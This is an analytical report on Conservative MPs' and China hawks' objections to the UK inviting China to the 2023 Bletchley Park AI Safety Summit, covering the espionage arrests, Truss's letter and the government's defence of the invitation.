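# Objections by Conservative MPs and China hawks to inviting China to the 2023 Bletchley AI summit

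## The summit, the invitation and British policy on China in 2023

In the autumn of 2023 the British government invited China to the AI Safety Summit, an intergovernmental meeting on the risks of advanced AI that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Several Conservative MPs who wanted a harder line with Beijing, politicians the British press calls "China hawks", objected, and the former prime minister Liz Truss asked her successor, Rishi Sunak, to reconsider. Sunak kept the invitation open. A Chinese vice-minister came, and China joined 27 other countries and the EU in endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on AI risk.

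The summit was about frontier AI, its organisers' term for the most capable general-purpose AI models. Officials worried that people would misuse such models, for instance to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and that developers might lose control of them. Those risks cross borders, so the organisers wanted governments to discuss them together, with AI companies and researchers. Sunak also hoped the summit would establish Britain as a leader on AI.

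China was an obvious country to invite because of the size of its AI industry, but its relations with Britain were poor. In a briefing for peers that summer, the House of Lords Library (2023) listed disputes over Taiwan, the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, the national security law Beijing had imposed on Hong Kong, and Huawei, the Chinese company whose equipment Britain had ordered out of its 5G network by the end of 2027. Britain also already objected to some of China's uses of AI. In its human rights report for 2021, the British government had criticised "predictive policing" algorithms and tracking software that singled out ethnic groups in Xinjiang.

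Sunak had made things more awkward by first saying that the summit would be open to "like-minded" countries. In September reporters asked his spokesman whether China counted as one. The spokesman did not say yes, and answered that China was an authoritarian country that "represents a significant challenge" (Hughes, 2023, *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row*).

### From the announcement to the summit

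The main events of 2023 ran as follows.

- 7 June: Sunak announced that Britain would host the summit later in the year.
- 30 August: James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, visited Beijing. No foreign secretary had been to China for five years.
- 9 and 10 September: The press revealed that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for China. Sunak raised the matter with the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, at the G20 summit in Delhi.
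- 11 September: MPs questioned ministers about the arrest in the Commons. Downing Street hinted that China would still receive an invitation to the AI summit.
- 19 September: Cleverly confirmed the invitation, on the ground that a meeting about AI safety could not leave out one of the leading AI nations.
- 26 October: Sunak defended the invitation in a speech on AI. In the same week Truss asked him by letter to reconsider it.
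- 1 and 2 November: The summit took place, with China present.

The campaign against the invitation began before the government had confirmed it. Within two days of the news of the researcher's arrest, City AM reported calls for Sunak to disinvite the Chinese delegates, in *Sunak's China challenge*. The week before Cleverly's announcement, Sir Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, told the Daily Mail that China should stay away, according to HuffPost UK. Truss's letter came more than six weeks after the first reports of the arrest, days before the summit.

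On 19 September, Sunak's representatives were still discussing with Beijing how China would take part, Hughes reported. Downing Street would not say whether the invitation had gone to President Xi Jinping, and it left the Chinese government to choose its representative.

### The critics

Most of the hawks knew one another from two organisations and a sanctions list.

The Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China (IPAC) is a cross-party international network of legislators who press for a tougher common policy on China. Duncan Smith helped found it in 2020, and Luke de Pulford was its director in 2023. In *Fears of ‘network of Chinese spies in Westminster’*, Mitchell (2023) quoted de Pulford as calling for an inquiry into the researcher's arrest and for accountability only "after due process".

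The China Research Group was a narrower body. Senior Conservative MPs launched it in April 2020 to look sceptically at Britain's relations with China. City AM noted that they modelled it on the European Research Group, the Conservative caucus that had campaigned over Brexit. Tom Tugendhat and then Alicia Kearns chaired the China group, according to Sky News in *Prosecutors drop charges against two men* (2025). Kearns also chaired the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee in 2023.

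China imposed the sanctions on nine British citizens in March 2021, in retaliation for penalties Britain had just placed on Chinese officials over abuses in Xinjiang. The House of Lords Library names five Conservative MPs among the nine: Duncan Smith, Tugendhat, Tim Loughton, Nusrat Ghani and Neil O'Brien. China also sanctioned two peers, Lord Alton and Baroness Kennedy, and the China Research Group.

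By the autumn of 2023 Tugendhat was security minister, and Ghani and O'Brien also held government posts. Ministers have to support government policy in public or resign, which probably explains why Duncan Smith and Loughton, both backbenchers, voiced most of the objections. Both men also had a personal stake in the issue. When news of the arrest broke, Loughton complained that the MPs "most in the firing line" had received no briefing. The Speaker, Sir Lindsay Hoyle, told the House on 11 September that officials had briefed only the "extremely small number of people who needed to know" (Hansard, *Commons Chamber*, 2023).

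Some of the ill feeling towards Sunak predated the summit. Tugendhat, Duncan Smith and another hawk, Bob Seely, had backed Truss against him in the 2022 Conservative leadership contest, and City AM attributed their choice to Truss's fierceness towards the Chinese Communist Party. AI was not their usual subject. In June 2023 Duncan Smith had opened a Commons debate on Hong Kong and asked why Britain had not sanctioned anybody in the territory's administration. For MPs like him, the invitation was a new instance of a policy they already opposed and had been fighting for months over a single word.

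### "Threat" or "challenge"

During the 2022 leadership contest, Sunak called China the "biggest long-term threat to Britain". The Jersey Evening Post's *Sunak under pressure to take tougher line with China* contrasted this with his milder language in office. In March 2023 his government's refresh of the integrated review, its statement of foreign and defence policy, described China as an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge".

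According to the House of Lords Library, the refresh divided policy on China into three strands. Under "protect", the government would tighten security wherever the Chinese Communist Party's actions endangered Britain's people, economy or institutions. "Align" meant working with allies, since ministers accepted that Britain had limited influence alone. "Engage" meant dealing with Beijing directly and in international forums. An invitation to an AI summit fits under the third strand, so ministers could present it as existing policy. Hawks who disliked the invitation therefore had reason to criticise the whole policy.

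In December 2022, Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee said it would support ministers if they began calling China a "threat", particularly if this came with a measured change of policy and not "empty rhetoric". The government partly agreed in its May 2023 reply. It shared the concern about the Chinese Communist Party's conduct, but thought it "impossible, impractical, and unwise to sum up China in one word".

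News of the researcher's arrest reopened the argument. Duncan Smith called the government's refusal to use the label "weak" and said that China was "penetrating all our institutions" as a result. Kemi Badenoch, the business secretary, replied that the choice of word reflected "how far you want to escalate things", and pointed to China's weight in the British economy. Trade between the two countries was worth £111 billion in 2022, making China Britain's fourth largest trading partner. Mitchell reported that the justice secretary, Alex Chalk, called China a "threat" in an interview and then corrected it to "challenge", in keeping with the official line.

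On 11 September, Truss asked Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, in the Commons whether he agreed that China was the largest threat to freedom and democracy, in Britain and in the world, and whether the government should designate it as such (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Debates between Oliver Dowden and Elizabeth Truss*, 2023). Dowden praised her record as foreign secretary and said she was "absolutely right", but described China as a "systemic challenge to our interests and values". He used the word "threat" only when he called China "the No. 1 state-based threat to our economic security". He also listed actions the government had taken, including the exclusion of Huawei from 5G networks and decisions on Chinese CCTV equipment and TikTok, but did not answer the question about designation.

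The two sides held similar views of Chinese conduct but disagreed about whether the state should formally call China a "threat", and what would follow if it did. The Jersey Evening Post described plans for one possible consequence, placing China on the "enhanced" tier of the National Security Act. Anyone working at the direction of the Chinese state, or of a firm with links to it, would then have to register and disclose their activities or risk prison. Like Sunak's ministers, Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, avoided the word "threat". He spoke of a "strategic challenge" instead.

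### The researcher's case

On 13 March 2023, counter-terrorism police arrested a man in his thirties in Oxfordshire and a man in his twenties in Edinburgh on suspicion of offences under the Official Secrets Act 1911. They released both on bail. The public and nearly all MPs learned of the arrests six months later.

The younger man, Christopher Cash, came from the hawks' own circle. He was a parliamentary researcher and director of the China Research Group, and had worked with Kearns. Cash insisted from the start that he was completely innocent. The other man, Christopher Berry, was a friend of Cash's who had held teaching posts in China since 2015. China's embassy in London called the espionage claim a fabrication and "malicious slander".

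Detectives passed a file to prosecutors in late 2023, and the Attorney General consented to charges on 3 April 2024, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Two men charged with Official Secrets Act offences* (2024). Berry and Cash were charged on 22 April. The Crown Prosecution Service's *CPS authorises charges against two men* alleges that each man obtained or communicated information that might be useful to an enemy, for a purpose prejudicial to the state. The alleged offences took place between December 2021 and 3 February 2023 for Berry, and between January 2022 and 3 February 2023 for Cash. Prosecutors also claimed that politically sensitive material had reached a Chinese intelligence agent, Tobin and Holden reported for Reuters. Both men denied the charges.

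On 15 September 2025, three weeks before the trial was due to begin, prosecutors told the Old Bailey that their evidence against the two men no longer met the required standard. Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb entered not guilty verdicts for both, as BBC News reported in *Charges dropped against two men accused of spying for China*. Cash's barrister, Henry Blaxland, told the court that scrutiny of the prosecution's evidence at trial would have shown there was no case to answer. His statement, which Garden Court Chambers published in *Prosecution drops charges against men accused of spying for China* (2025), also said that newspapers had destroyed Cash's reputation by naming him as a spy before he was charged.

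In September 2023 the hawks were reacting to the arrests of Cash and Berry, which never led to a finding that either man had done anything wrong. Any case for keeping China out of Bletchley Park therefore has to rest on other grounds.

The prosecution failed over the word "threat", which Truss and Dowden had also argued about. Stephen Parkinson, the Director of Public Prosecutions, explained why in the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2025). The 1911 Act required prosecutors to show that the information could help an "enemy", and they planned to do this by showing that China was a threat to national security. In May 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled in Roussev, another espionage case, which concerned Russia, that prosecutors could argue this way. But Parkinson's team took the ruling to mean that they had to prove China was a current threat at the time of the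 alleged offences.

In June 2024 the prosecutors asked their witness, the deputy national security adviser Matthew Collins, for evidence on that point. Collins gave a second statement describing China as a threat to economic security, which is close to what Dowden had told Truss, but it was not enough. On 14 August 2025 the lead prosecution barrister, Tom Little, met Collins and asked directly whether China had posed an active threat to national security during the period in question. Collins would not say that it had, and Little concluded that a judge would stop the trial before the jury could consider a verdict.

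Collins maintained that he could give evidence only in line with government policy at the time, which was the policy of the Conservative governments in office between December 2021 and February 2023. None of them had formally given China the label that the hawks wanted. The prosecutors thought they were asking a question of fact. The committee thought the threats Collins had described plainly amounted to an active threat to national security, and it was surprised that prosecutors considered the evidence too weak to go before a jury. Emily Thornberry, a Labour MP on the committee, had pressed Parkinson on why twelve jurors could not decide whether China was an enemy.

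Some suspected that officials had let the case collapse to protect relations with Beijing. The committee found no evidence of a co-ordinated effort to do so, but it called parts of the process "shambolic" in its announcement, in WiredGov's *China spy case* (2025). In its reply, published in February 2026 in the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Espionage cases and the Official Secrets Acts*, the government accepted that prosecutors and officials had misunderstood each other about Collins's role, and promised guidance for government witnesses in future national security trials.

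## The case for keeping China out

Two Conservatives made most of the public case against the invitation. In September 2023, Sir Iain Duncan Smith argued that China was a threat and that engaging with it made Britain look weak. In late October, Liz Truss wrote to Sunak with several reasons to withdraw the invitation. Other hawks warned about Chinese espionage that autumn. Their warnings could also support an argument against the invitation, though most concerned Parliament, universities and British industry rather than Bletchley Park.

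### Truss's letter

Truss posted her letter on X on 26 October, after Sunak had defended the invitation in a speech that morning. City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* printed much of it. She was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation. Each of her reasons supports withdrawing it only when combined with a premise she didn't state.

She began with China's record, writing that the Chinese state had "used and abused technology to aid its oppression of millions". Ministers largely agreed, having themselves criticised the policing software used in Xinjiang. Lord Alton, one of the two peers China sanctioned in 2021, had pressed the same point for years. In a speech on 19 October, published as *House of Lords Debate on the Intelligence and Security Committee report* (2023), he said he had raised the Chinese firm Hikvision's surveillance cameras, which he called "tools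 of genocide", more than 25 times since January 2020.

This record justifies withdrawing the invitation only if a government that uses technology in this way should have no say in the rules for it, or if a seat at Bletchley Park would make that government more respectable. The problem with the first argument is that the summit was about dangers such as AI-assisted bioweapons, and a state that runs a brutal surveillance system can still want to keep bioweapons away from terrorists. Added respectability is a real drawback, but probably a small one, because China already had a permanent seat on the UN Security Council.

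Duncan Smith came closer to a sound argument. In an article in late October, he called for the summit to "discuss the already huge and growing threat posed by that country". The quotation comes from *AI summit not a tool to dictate high-tech rules* (Zhang, 2023), a hostile column in the state-run China Daily that called his charge about surveillance "groundless". But his demand suggests a drawback of inviting China. Hosts who want China to attend have a reason to keep state surveillance off the agenda, while democracies meeting alone could have discussed it freely.

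Truss also claimed that Beijing had a "fundamentally different attitude to the West about AI", which it saw as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". The national security purpose does little to distinguish China from Britain. Devlin (2023) reports in *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak* that Lord Sedwill, a former national security adviser, had called AI "the future of defence capability" that June. State control is the real difference, and even Bob Seely, a hawk who supported the invitation, worried that dictators would use AI to detect dissent early.

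This objection depends on an unstated premise that governments must share a purpose before they can usefully agree on safety. That is too strong as a general rule, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms-control treaties while each regarded the other's system as a menace. It is more plausible that a government that values AI as an instrument of control will try to steer any common text towards wording that permits such control. That would be a reason to watch the drafting closely, but it would be a reason to exclude China only if the other governments could not resist such wording.

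### The Huawei comparison

Truss then turned to Dowden's 2020 decision, as digital secretary, to order the removal of Huawei from the 5G networks. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* (2023) quotes her as writing that "these and other concerns were a significant factor" in that decision. She called it "the correct call" and said it "should have informed decisions about invitations".

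The comparison has some force because Dowden's defence of removing the Chinese company's equipment from the phone network supported Truss's argument. According to Hansard, he told MPs on 11 September that on purely economic grounds Britain should not have removed it, but that the government had put national security first. If ministers would accept an economic cost to keep the company out of the network, Truss could reasonably ask why they wanted Chinese officials in a room with the people who build frontier AI.

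Her account of why Britain acted is doubtful, though. She attributed the decision to "these concerns", meaning Beijing's attitude to AI. The House of Lords Library records that the government announced the phase-out in July 2020 on the advice of the National Cyber Security Centre, and lists it under cybersecurity. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) attributes Huawei's exclusion to its close association with the Chinese government. Alton said ministers changed their minds only after amendments in the Lords, a serious rebellion in the Commons, and pressure from the United States, Australia and other allies.

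The risks also differ. Equipment stays in a network for years and takes years to remove. It needs updates and spare parts, so its maker keeps some access to it and the operator comes to depend on that maker. A hostile state could use that access and dependence to collect data or threaten disruption.

A delegate at a two-day meeting gains no comparable power. Even if he learned more than the hosts intended, he could not switch anything off afterwards. The hosts also have a good deal of control over what he hears and reads. Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, said that the summit would deal with safety and "absolutely not" with innovations in AI, which Britain "would not want to share with anybody but our allies" (City AM's *UK minister*).

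Truss's argument assumes that the reasoning behind the 2020 Huawei decision also covers the Bletchley Park invitation, and that assumption mostly fails. The decision would be a much better precedent for keeping Chinese suppliers out of British data centres. The general principle that security comes before other advantages does apply to both cases. Ministers must therefore assess the risk of inviting China, but the principle doesn't determine what they will find.

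### Promises and allies

Truss also wrote that "no reasonable person" expected China to keep to what the summit agreed, given Beijing's "cavalier attitude to international law". A week earlier, Alton had told the Lords that China had dismantled Hong Kong's autonomy in "total breach" of the Sino-British joint declaration, the treaty under which Britain handed over the territory. He said that China had also just sent North Koreans back to Pyongyang by force, contrary to the 1951 refugee convention.

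Other benefits, such as contact between officials or a better idea of what the Chinese government feared, could justify the invitation even if Truss was right about compliance. Her argument therefore depends on compliance being the main benefit on offer. Horsfall rejects that premise in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, an opinion piece in the South China Morning Post. Horsfall concedes that Truss's prediction "may well be true" but still thinks Britain was right to invite China, because it was trying to build a consensus on AI risks.

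The worry that China would break its promises is a serious objection to any future treaty limiting AI. If Western companies slowed down because China had promised to do the same, and China then carried on, the West would be worse off than with no agreement. The worry has much less force against the 2023 summit, where Sunak was seeking the first globally agreed statement on the nature of AI risks, because a government that endorses a description of risks makes few promises it could break. Truss could have replied that such a small commitment from China did not justify giving it the prestige of attending.

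Finally, according to Chatham House, she stressed the need for Britain to work with allies rather than with "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy".

This objection holds only if China's presence would harm Britain's relations with its allies, and there was some sign that it might. Press reports before the summit suggested that American and EU officials would prefer China to stay away. The United States had just tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Chatham House described "an underlying expectation" that Britain would move closer to the American approach. Alton told the Lords that Britain's failure to act with its allies over Huawei had cost significant sums and damaged the country's reputation.

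But the White House then said that it was "fine" with China attending. *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reported that it also confirmed, on the day Truss's letter appeared, that Vice-President Kamala Harris would go to Bletchley Park. The US may have preferred that China not be there, but it was not staying away because of it. Truss could still say that Britain ought to choose better company, but it was now hard to argue that the invitation was driving away Britain's most important ally.

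A narrower, more defensible argument for excluding China is that allies may speak less candidly when Chinese officials are listening, whether or not those allies object to the invitation. The government seems to have accepted this, since it planned to reserve some sessions for like-minded countries.

### Duncan Smith on weakness

Duncan Smith's objection came six weeks before Truss's letter and had little to do with AI. He made it on 11 September in an interview about the parliamentary researcher's arrest, and his words became the headline of Channel 4 News' *‘I don’t believe [China] should be at the AI summit’* (2023). That same week he told the Daily Mail that China was not part of the "free world" and that, until Britain woke up to the threat, "engaging with them only makes us look weak" (HuffPost UK).

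Duncan Smith was willing to deal with Beijing, but he wanted penalties first and talks afterwards. Later that week he said that he had no "problem" with engagement and wanted ministers to "engage from a position of strength", as PoliticsHome's *Government Accused Of A "Wishy Washy" Stance On China* reported. He said Britain should tell China to "cease and desist", and warn it that the relationship would become impossible if the interference went on. He had already asked Dowden in the Commons why the government did not call China a threat, act on that basis and "sanction some people" (Parallel Parliament's *Security Update* (2023)).

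Behind this lies the premise that Beijing treats an invitation as a concession, and that a concession made without penalties encourages it to carry on as before. Tim Loughton supplied the best evidence for it in the Commons on 11 September. He listed four episodes:

- MI5 had issued an alert about a person it suspected of interference in Parliament. (Another MP pointed out that police had never arrested or charged her.)
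- The Chinese consul general in Manchester had thought it his job "to attack demonstrators", and Britain had expelled nobody.
- The government had promised to abolish the Confucius Institutes, Chinese-backed language and culture centres, and had not done so.
- James Cleverly had promised to raise the cases of the sanctioned MPs and of Jimmy Lai, a publisher jailed in Hong Kong, on his visit to Beijing, and "came away with nothing".

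Loughton said that there had been "no consequences" in each case, and that the Chinese knew there would be none. He did not mention the AI summit, but Cleverly confirmed China's invitation eight days later. Anyone who accepted Loughton's list could have added the invitation as a fifth item.

It is hard to say what would count against this argument. In the same debate, a Conservative backbencher asked Dowden for any evidence that China had changed its behaviour in response to Britain's tougher measures. Dowden answered that Britain had blocked Chinese acquisitions of British companies, which was a British action rather than a change in Chinese behaviour. One could conclude that toughness doesn't change Beijing's behaviour either, but the hawks would say that nobody had yet been tough enough.

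Calling the invitation a concession also assumes that China badly wanted to come. Chatham House thought on 30 October that Beijing was leaving itself room to withdraw at the last minute, and Sunak admitted that he could not be certain China would attend. These doubts make the invitation look less like a concession, but they hardly answer the charge of weakness, since Britain was publicly waiting to find out whether China would come.

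Duncan Smith's best-known phrase from these months, that the government's stance "smells of appeasement", was about Cleverly's trip to Beijing at the end of August. Forrest and Devlin's article on Truss's letter also reported the phrase, and a reader could easily take it as a comment on the summit. Duncan Smith called the trip "the latest stage of project Kowtow", according to The Independent's *James Cleverly’s China visit is ‘latest stage of project Kowtow’*. He thought the government was afraid of upsetting China because it wanted more business. He was attacking China policy in general, before the government had confirmed any invitation. He called the invitation itself "astonishing".

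### The espionage argument

The hawks mostly did not warn that Chinese delegates would spy at Bletchley Park, even though the news about the parliamentary researcher drove much of the campaign against the invitation. The passages of Truss's letter that City AM printed contain nothing about spying. Duncan Smith brought up the summit in an interview about the researcher's arrest, but his reported objection was that engagement looked weak. The material for a full espionage argument comes from official sources that were not about the summit.

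The main source for the case against inviting China is a July 2023 report on China by the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence agencies. It describes a "whole-of-state" approach, in which Beijing may co-opt companies, universities and ordinary citizens into espionage, "willingly or unwillingly". The committee saw the greatest risk to Britain in China's ambition to become a technological and economic superpower on which other countries rely. It found that China had managed to "successfully penetrate every sector of the UK's economy" and that Britain's resources for dealing with the threat had been "completely inadequate". Lord Alton, who quoted the report at length in October, told the Lords that this was "not hawks speaking".

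Ministers disputed some of this, pointing out that most of the committee's evidence dated from 2020, before they had toughened their policy. But they conceded on the central charge, accepting in their reply of 14 September that Chinese action "crosses the line from influence into interference". In October MI5 warned that suspected Chinese spies had approached more than 20,000 people, a figure Horsfall cites as one reason for the lack of trust between the two countries.

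Applied to the summit, the argument would be roughly that China wants to lead in AI and collects foreign technology by every route open to it. It approaches large numbers of people and can use scientists and company staff as well as intelligence officers. The summit would gather about 100 people, including world leaders and staff of the leading AI companies, in one place for two days. By inviting China, Britain would give its delegation a chance to find out who knew what and make contacts it could follow up later.

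This worry is reasonable, but it is unclear how much risk the summit would add. The approaches MI5 counted did not depend on a summit, so excluding China would not have stopped them. The hosts would also know who the Chinese delegates were, but they would not know the identity of a stranger contacting an engineer. And information can flow both ways at a meeting. Alicia Kearns, for whom the arrested researcher had worked, told Devlin in June that Britain should invite China because "we need to better understand" its AI capabilities. Tobias Ellwood, who chaired the Commons defence committee, also said that China should "absolutely" be there. Both spoke before the arrests became public, but their comments show that some Conservatives with a close interest in security did not want China excluded.

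IPAC seems to have taken no collective position on the summit, and its members spoke as individuals. In September, its director, Luke de Pulford, responded to the government's reply to the ISC by telling PoliticsHome that ministers were "inching in the right direction" but had to be "dragged kicking and screaming every inch of the way". He was discussing human rights, Hong Kong and economic dependency. Alton's speech of 19 October covered Huawei, Hikvision, universities, electric cars and the MI5 warnings, but did not mention the summit, which was less than two weeks away.

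Two MPs raised the espionage concern with the government directly. On 19 September, the day Cleverly confirmed the invitation, one asked the science department what assessment it had made of the effect on national security. The department replied four weeks later. It repeated the three strands of China policy and said that inviting China was in the national interest, but described no assessment (UK Parliament's *China* (2023)). The other MP asked whether BGI Group, a Chinese genomics company, had been invited. The minister Paul Scully replied on 23 October. He neither confirmed nor denied it, and said only that the government had "actively considered national security" in choosing its guests (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023)).

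## How the government defended the invitation

Ministers mostly defended the invitation by arguing that nobody could make AI safe without China. They gave different reasons for this, each addressing a different objection. They said much less about Duncan Smith's complaint that the invitation made Britain look weak.

### Why ministers thought safety needed China

James Cleverly gave the simplest version of the argument when he confirmed the invitation on 19 September. Hughes quoted him as saying that "we cannot keep the UK public safe from the risks of AI" if Britain shut out one of the leading AI nations. This is a fair reply to those who, like Truss, would rather Britain worked with its allies, because a model built in China could still help somebody attack Britain even if the allies agreed on precautions among themselves.

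The argument shows only that Britain needed some contact with China about AI. Cleverly had been in Beijing three weeks earlier and could have pursued the subject there or at the UN. Truss doubted that a visit to Bletchley Park would change China's behaviour, and Cleverly did not explain why it would.

His premise that China was a leading AI nation was sound, though Chinese chatbots were still behind. In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), Jeffrey Ding, a professor who studies Chinese technology, said China and the US were the two major players in developing frontier models. He added that ChatGPT sometimes outperformed the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot even in Chinese, but that heavy Chinese investment could soon change this. Because the summit was about the dangers of future models, it had good reason to include a country that was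 catching up.

Oliver Dowden gave a better reason for having China at this particular meeting. In late September, during the UN General Assembly, he told the Financial Times, "I don’t think we can have meaningful multilateralism without engaging with China." If Britain wanted a global agreement, separate talks with Beijing would not produce one. Dowden acknowledged that Britain differed from countries with "less liberal democratic models", but he did not think this ruled out dealing with them. He also said that he was "totally clear about the national security implications of China". Truss would cite his Huawei decision against the invitation a month later, but he evidently saw no contradiction between that decision and inviting China.

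Jonathan Berry, Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, warned on 18 October in UKTN's *Conservative AI boss on safety summit aims and risk of snubbing China* that snubbing China could lead to a "bipolar world" in which two camps handled frontier risks differently and everyone was less safe. In the week of the summit, he told City AM that there could not be one Chinese method of ensuring safety and another for everybody else.

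Camrose argued that China's different attitude to AI, which Truss saw as a reason to keep it out, was a reason to bring it in before the two approaches drifted further apart. His argument works only if talking can change the Chinese approach, and he was very optimistic that it could. He told UKTN that when a risk could destroy the species, "other considerations are largely put aside", though the hawks had a long list of disputes in which Beijing had not put them aside. He also did not think any country would hold back for fear of giving a rival an advantage in safety, but his only support for this was that he didn't "feel" anyone attending would think that way.

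Sunak was more careful in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), telling an audience at the Royal Society on 26 October that a serious AI strategy had to involve "at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers. He thus conceded that the attempt might fail. Truss's prediction that China would not keep its word was a somewhat weaker objection as a result, since Sunak had not promised that it would.

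Almost any invitation would meet such a modest standard, so whether trying was worthwhile depends on what Britain stood to gain and what it risked. In the same speech, Sunak described two gains, the agreed statement on AI's risks and a global panel of experts, nominated by the countries and organisations attending, to report on the state of the science. He took the idea for the panel from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Both would be worth much less without China, and neither requires much trust, because other scientists can check what a scientific report claims.

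After the summit, Sunak repeated his argument in an interview with Elon Musk, who called China's involvement "essential". In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, an article for the Institute for Government think tank, Gill thought that Sunak had withstood the controversy. But Gill added that seeking a businessman's approval for the decision might seem to devalue the office of prime minister.

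Jeremy Hunt, the chancellor, argued that China was not going to go away and that Britain could hold a dialogue with it without compromising its values. Of these arguments, Hunt's comes closest to answering Duncan Smith, but it misses his main complaint. Duncan Smith worried that if Britain invited China without first imposing penalties, Beijing would conclude that it could interfere without consequences. Britain could give that impression even if it kept its values.

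### Safety talks and trade secrets

Camrose said the summit would leave out innovations. This addresses the worry that Chinese officials would learn how to build better models, but safety and innovation are harder to separate than he implied.

The government's programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), listed a first-day discussion of how frontier models might worsen biological and cyber risks, and another on sudden leaps in capability and the methods people were developing to forecast them. An expert explaining why a model is dangerous may have to describe what it can do, which would also interest a rival developer.

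The organisers planned to publish the conclusions of every session, so a Chinese official could have read much of what was discussed without attending. A delegate at the summit could also have heard unpublished remarks and made contacts, which would have been just as easy to make in a discussion limited to safety.

### Bob Seely's view

Bob Seely, a China hawk who sat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, disagreed with Truss. On the day she published her letter, he told Forrest and Devlin that the invitation was "broadly good news".

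Seely shared many of the other hawks' fears. He saw a risk that China would "see what everyone is up to, and then do their own thing", a worry about both espionage and broken promises. But he thought it would be worse to shut China out "before the conversation has started", and he still had some hope that it would change. He could therefore agree with most of Truss's description of China and still reject her conclusion, without relying on Camrose's belief that countries would put their rivalry aside.

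He also expected open and closed societies to develop separate approaches to AI and to compete for "countries in the middle", including India and the states of the Middle East and South America. This complicates his case, because Brazil, Chile, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all came to Bletchley Park, and the invitation let China present its views to governments he hoped the open societies would win over. But China could reach those governments without Britain's help, and at Bletchley Park Western ministers were there to respond. On balance this probably favours inviting China, though Seely did not spell out the argument.

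### What ministers told Parliament about security

Paul Scully gave the science department's written answer on 17 October, the day it was due according to UK Parliament. His answer described no assessment of the security risk.

Scully restated the policy on China and then described the risks of frontier AI, including "misuse leading to biological or cyber-attacks". He repeated Cleverly's sentence almost word for word and said the government had "therefore determined" that the invitation was in the national interest.

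The MP had asked about danger from the guests, but Scully mentioned only dangers from AI. By saying "therefore", he also justified the decision entirely by the benefit of having China there. He did not mention any drawback, even to say that it was small or that the hosts could manage it.

Officials may still have assessed the risk. Governments rarely publish such assessments, and describing the precautions could have helped people get round them. But Scully could have said that officials had made an assessment without revealing its contents. Six days later, he came close to doing so in his answer about BGI Group.

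According to Parallel Parliament, Scully said there that numbers were limited and that the purpose of considering national security was to ensure that "partnerships and invitees" matched Britain's security interests. China was an invitee, so read literally this covers the Chinese government as well. It is the nearest thing to an assurance in the two answers, and it is thin. Scully did not say who had considered the matter or what they had concluded. (The limit was about 100, but about 150 people came in the end, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).)

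The best evidence that the government took the risk seriously is that it decided to keep China out of part of the summit.

### The compromise on attendance

Press reports in September suggested that Britain might let Chinese officials attend for only one of the two days, partly because of fears of espionage. The reporters' sources said the arrest of the parliamentary researcher was not the cause. If they were right, officials had security concerns of their own and were not simply making a concession to the MPs who had protested after the arrest.

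Ministers took weeks to settle the terms. In late September Dowden told the Financial Times that Britain was still "working through" how China would take part. The programme, published on 16 October, split the second day into two meetings. Sunak would meet a small group of governments, companies and experts, while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, would "reconvene international counterparts to agree next steps". The programme did not specify which countries would attend each meeting.

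On 26 October Dowden confirmed that China had accepted the invitation (LBC, *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden*, 2023). Forrest and Devlin wrote the same day that Chinese officials would take part on the first day but would not be invited to the second, which was for like-minded countries. Dowden was vaguer on Bloomberg TV on 1 November. "There are some sessions where we have like-minded countries working together", he said, and it might not be appropriate for China to join those.

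Sunak at first applied the term "like-minded" to the whole summit. By November it applied to only some of the sessions, so the government could invite China without claiming that China was like-minded.

### What happened on each day

China's delegate was Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science and technology. On the first day, 1 November, he shared the stage at the opening session with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, as Henshall reported. The Chinese delegation then joined discussions on AI safety, according to Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation at AI safety summit* (2023).

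OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were also due to take part in that day's roundtables, according to the UK government's *Nations and AI experts convene for day one*. The limits on China's attendance therefore did not keep its officials away from the people who build frontier models, and anyone who mainly feared that Chinese delegates would make industry contacts had little reason to feel reassured.

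Accounts conflict on whether Wu attended the second day. He was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph, and when a journalist asked Sunak at his press conference why China had been excluded, Sunak did not answer directly. The next day China's science ministry said that Wu had been there, at a ministerial meeting (Reuters, *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*, 2023). A British spokesperson would not comment on individual countries.

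Wu probably did not sit with the leaders, although the headline on the Reuters story implies otherwise. Sunak's group produced a statement on testing AI models, and the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the governments behind it as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the US and the UK, together with the EU. China is not on that list, and The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) does not include it among the governments expected at Sunak's first session.

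Wu most likely went to the parallel meeting led by Donelan. Donelan was the minister for science and technology, so a vice-minister from the Chinese science ministry was a natural, though junior, guest. The meeting also fits the Chinese ministry's description of a ministerial meeting.

Two more documents are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. According to the chair's summary, digital ministers committed to working together on a report on the science of frontier AI, and countries agreed on 2 November to support it. The UK government's *“State of the Science” Report* (2023) lists China among the countries that agreed, but the list covers every country represented at Bletchley Park, so it doesn't show who attended a particular meeting. Britain also published summaries of that day's ministerial roundtables in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which name the British ministers who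 chaired them but no foreign delegates.

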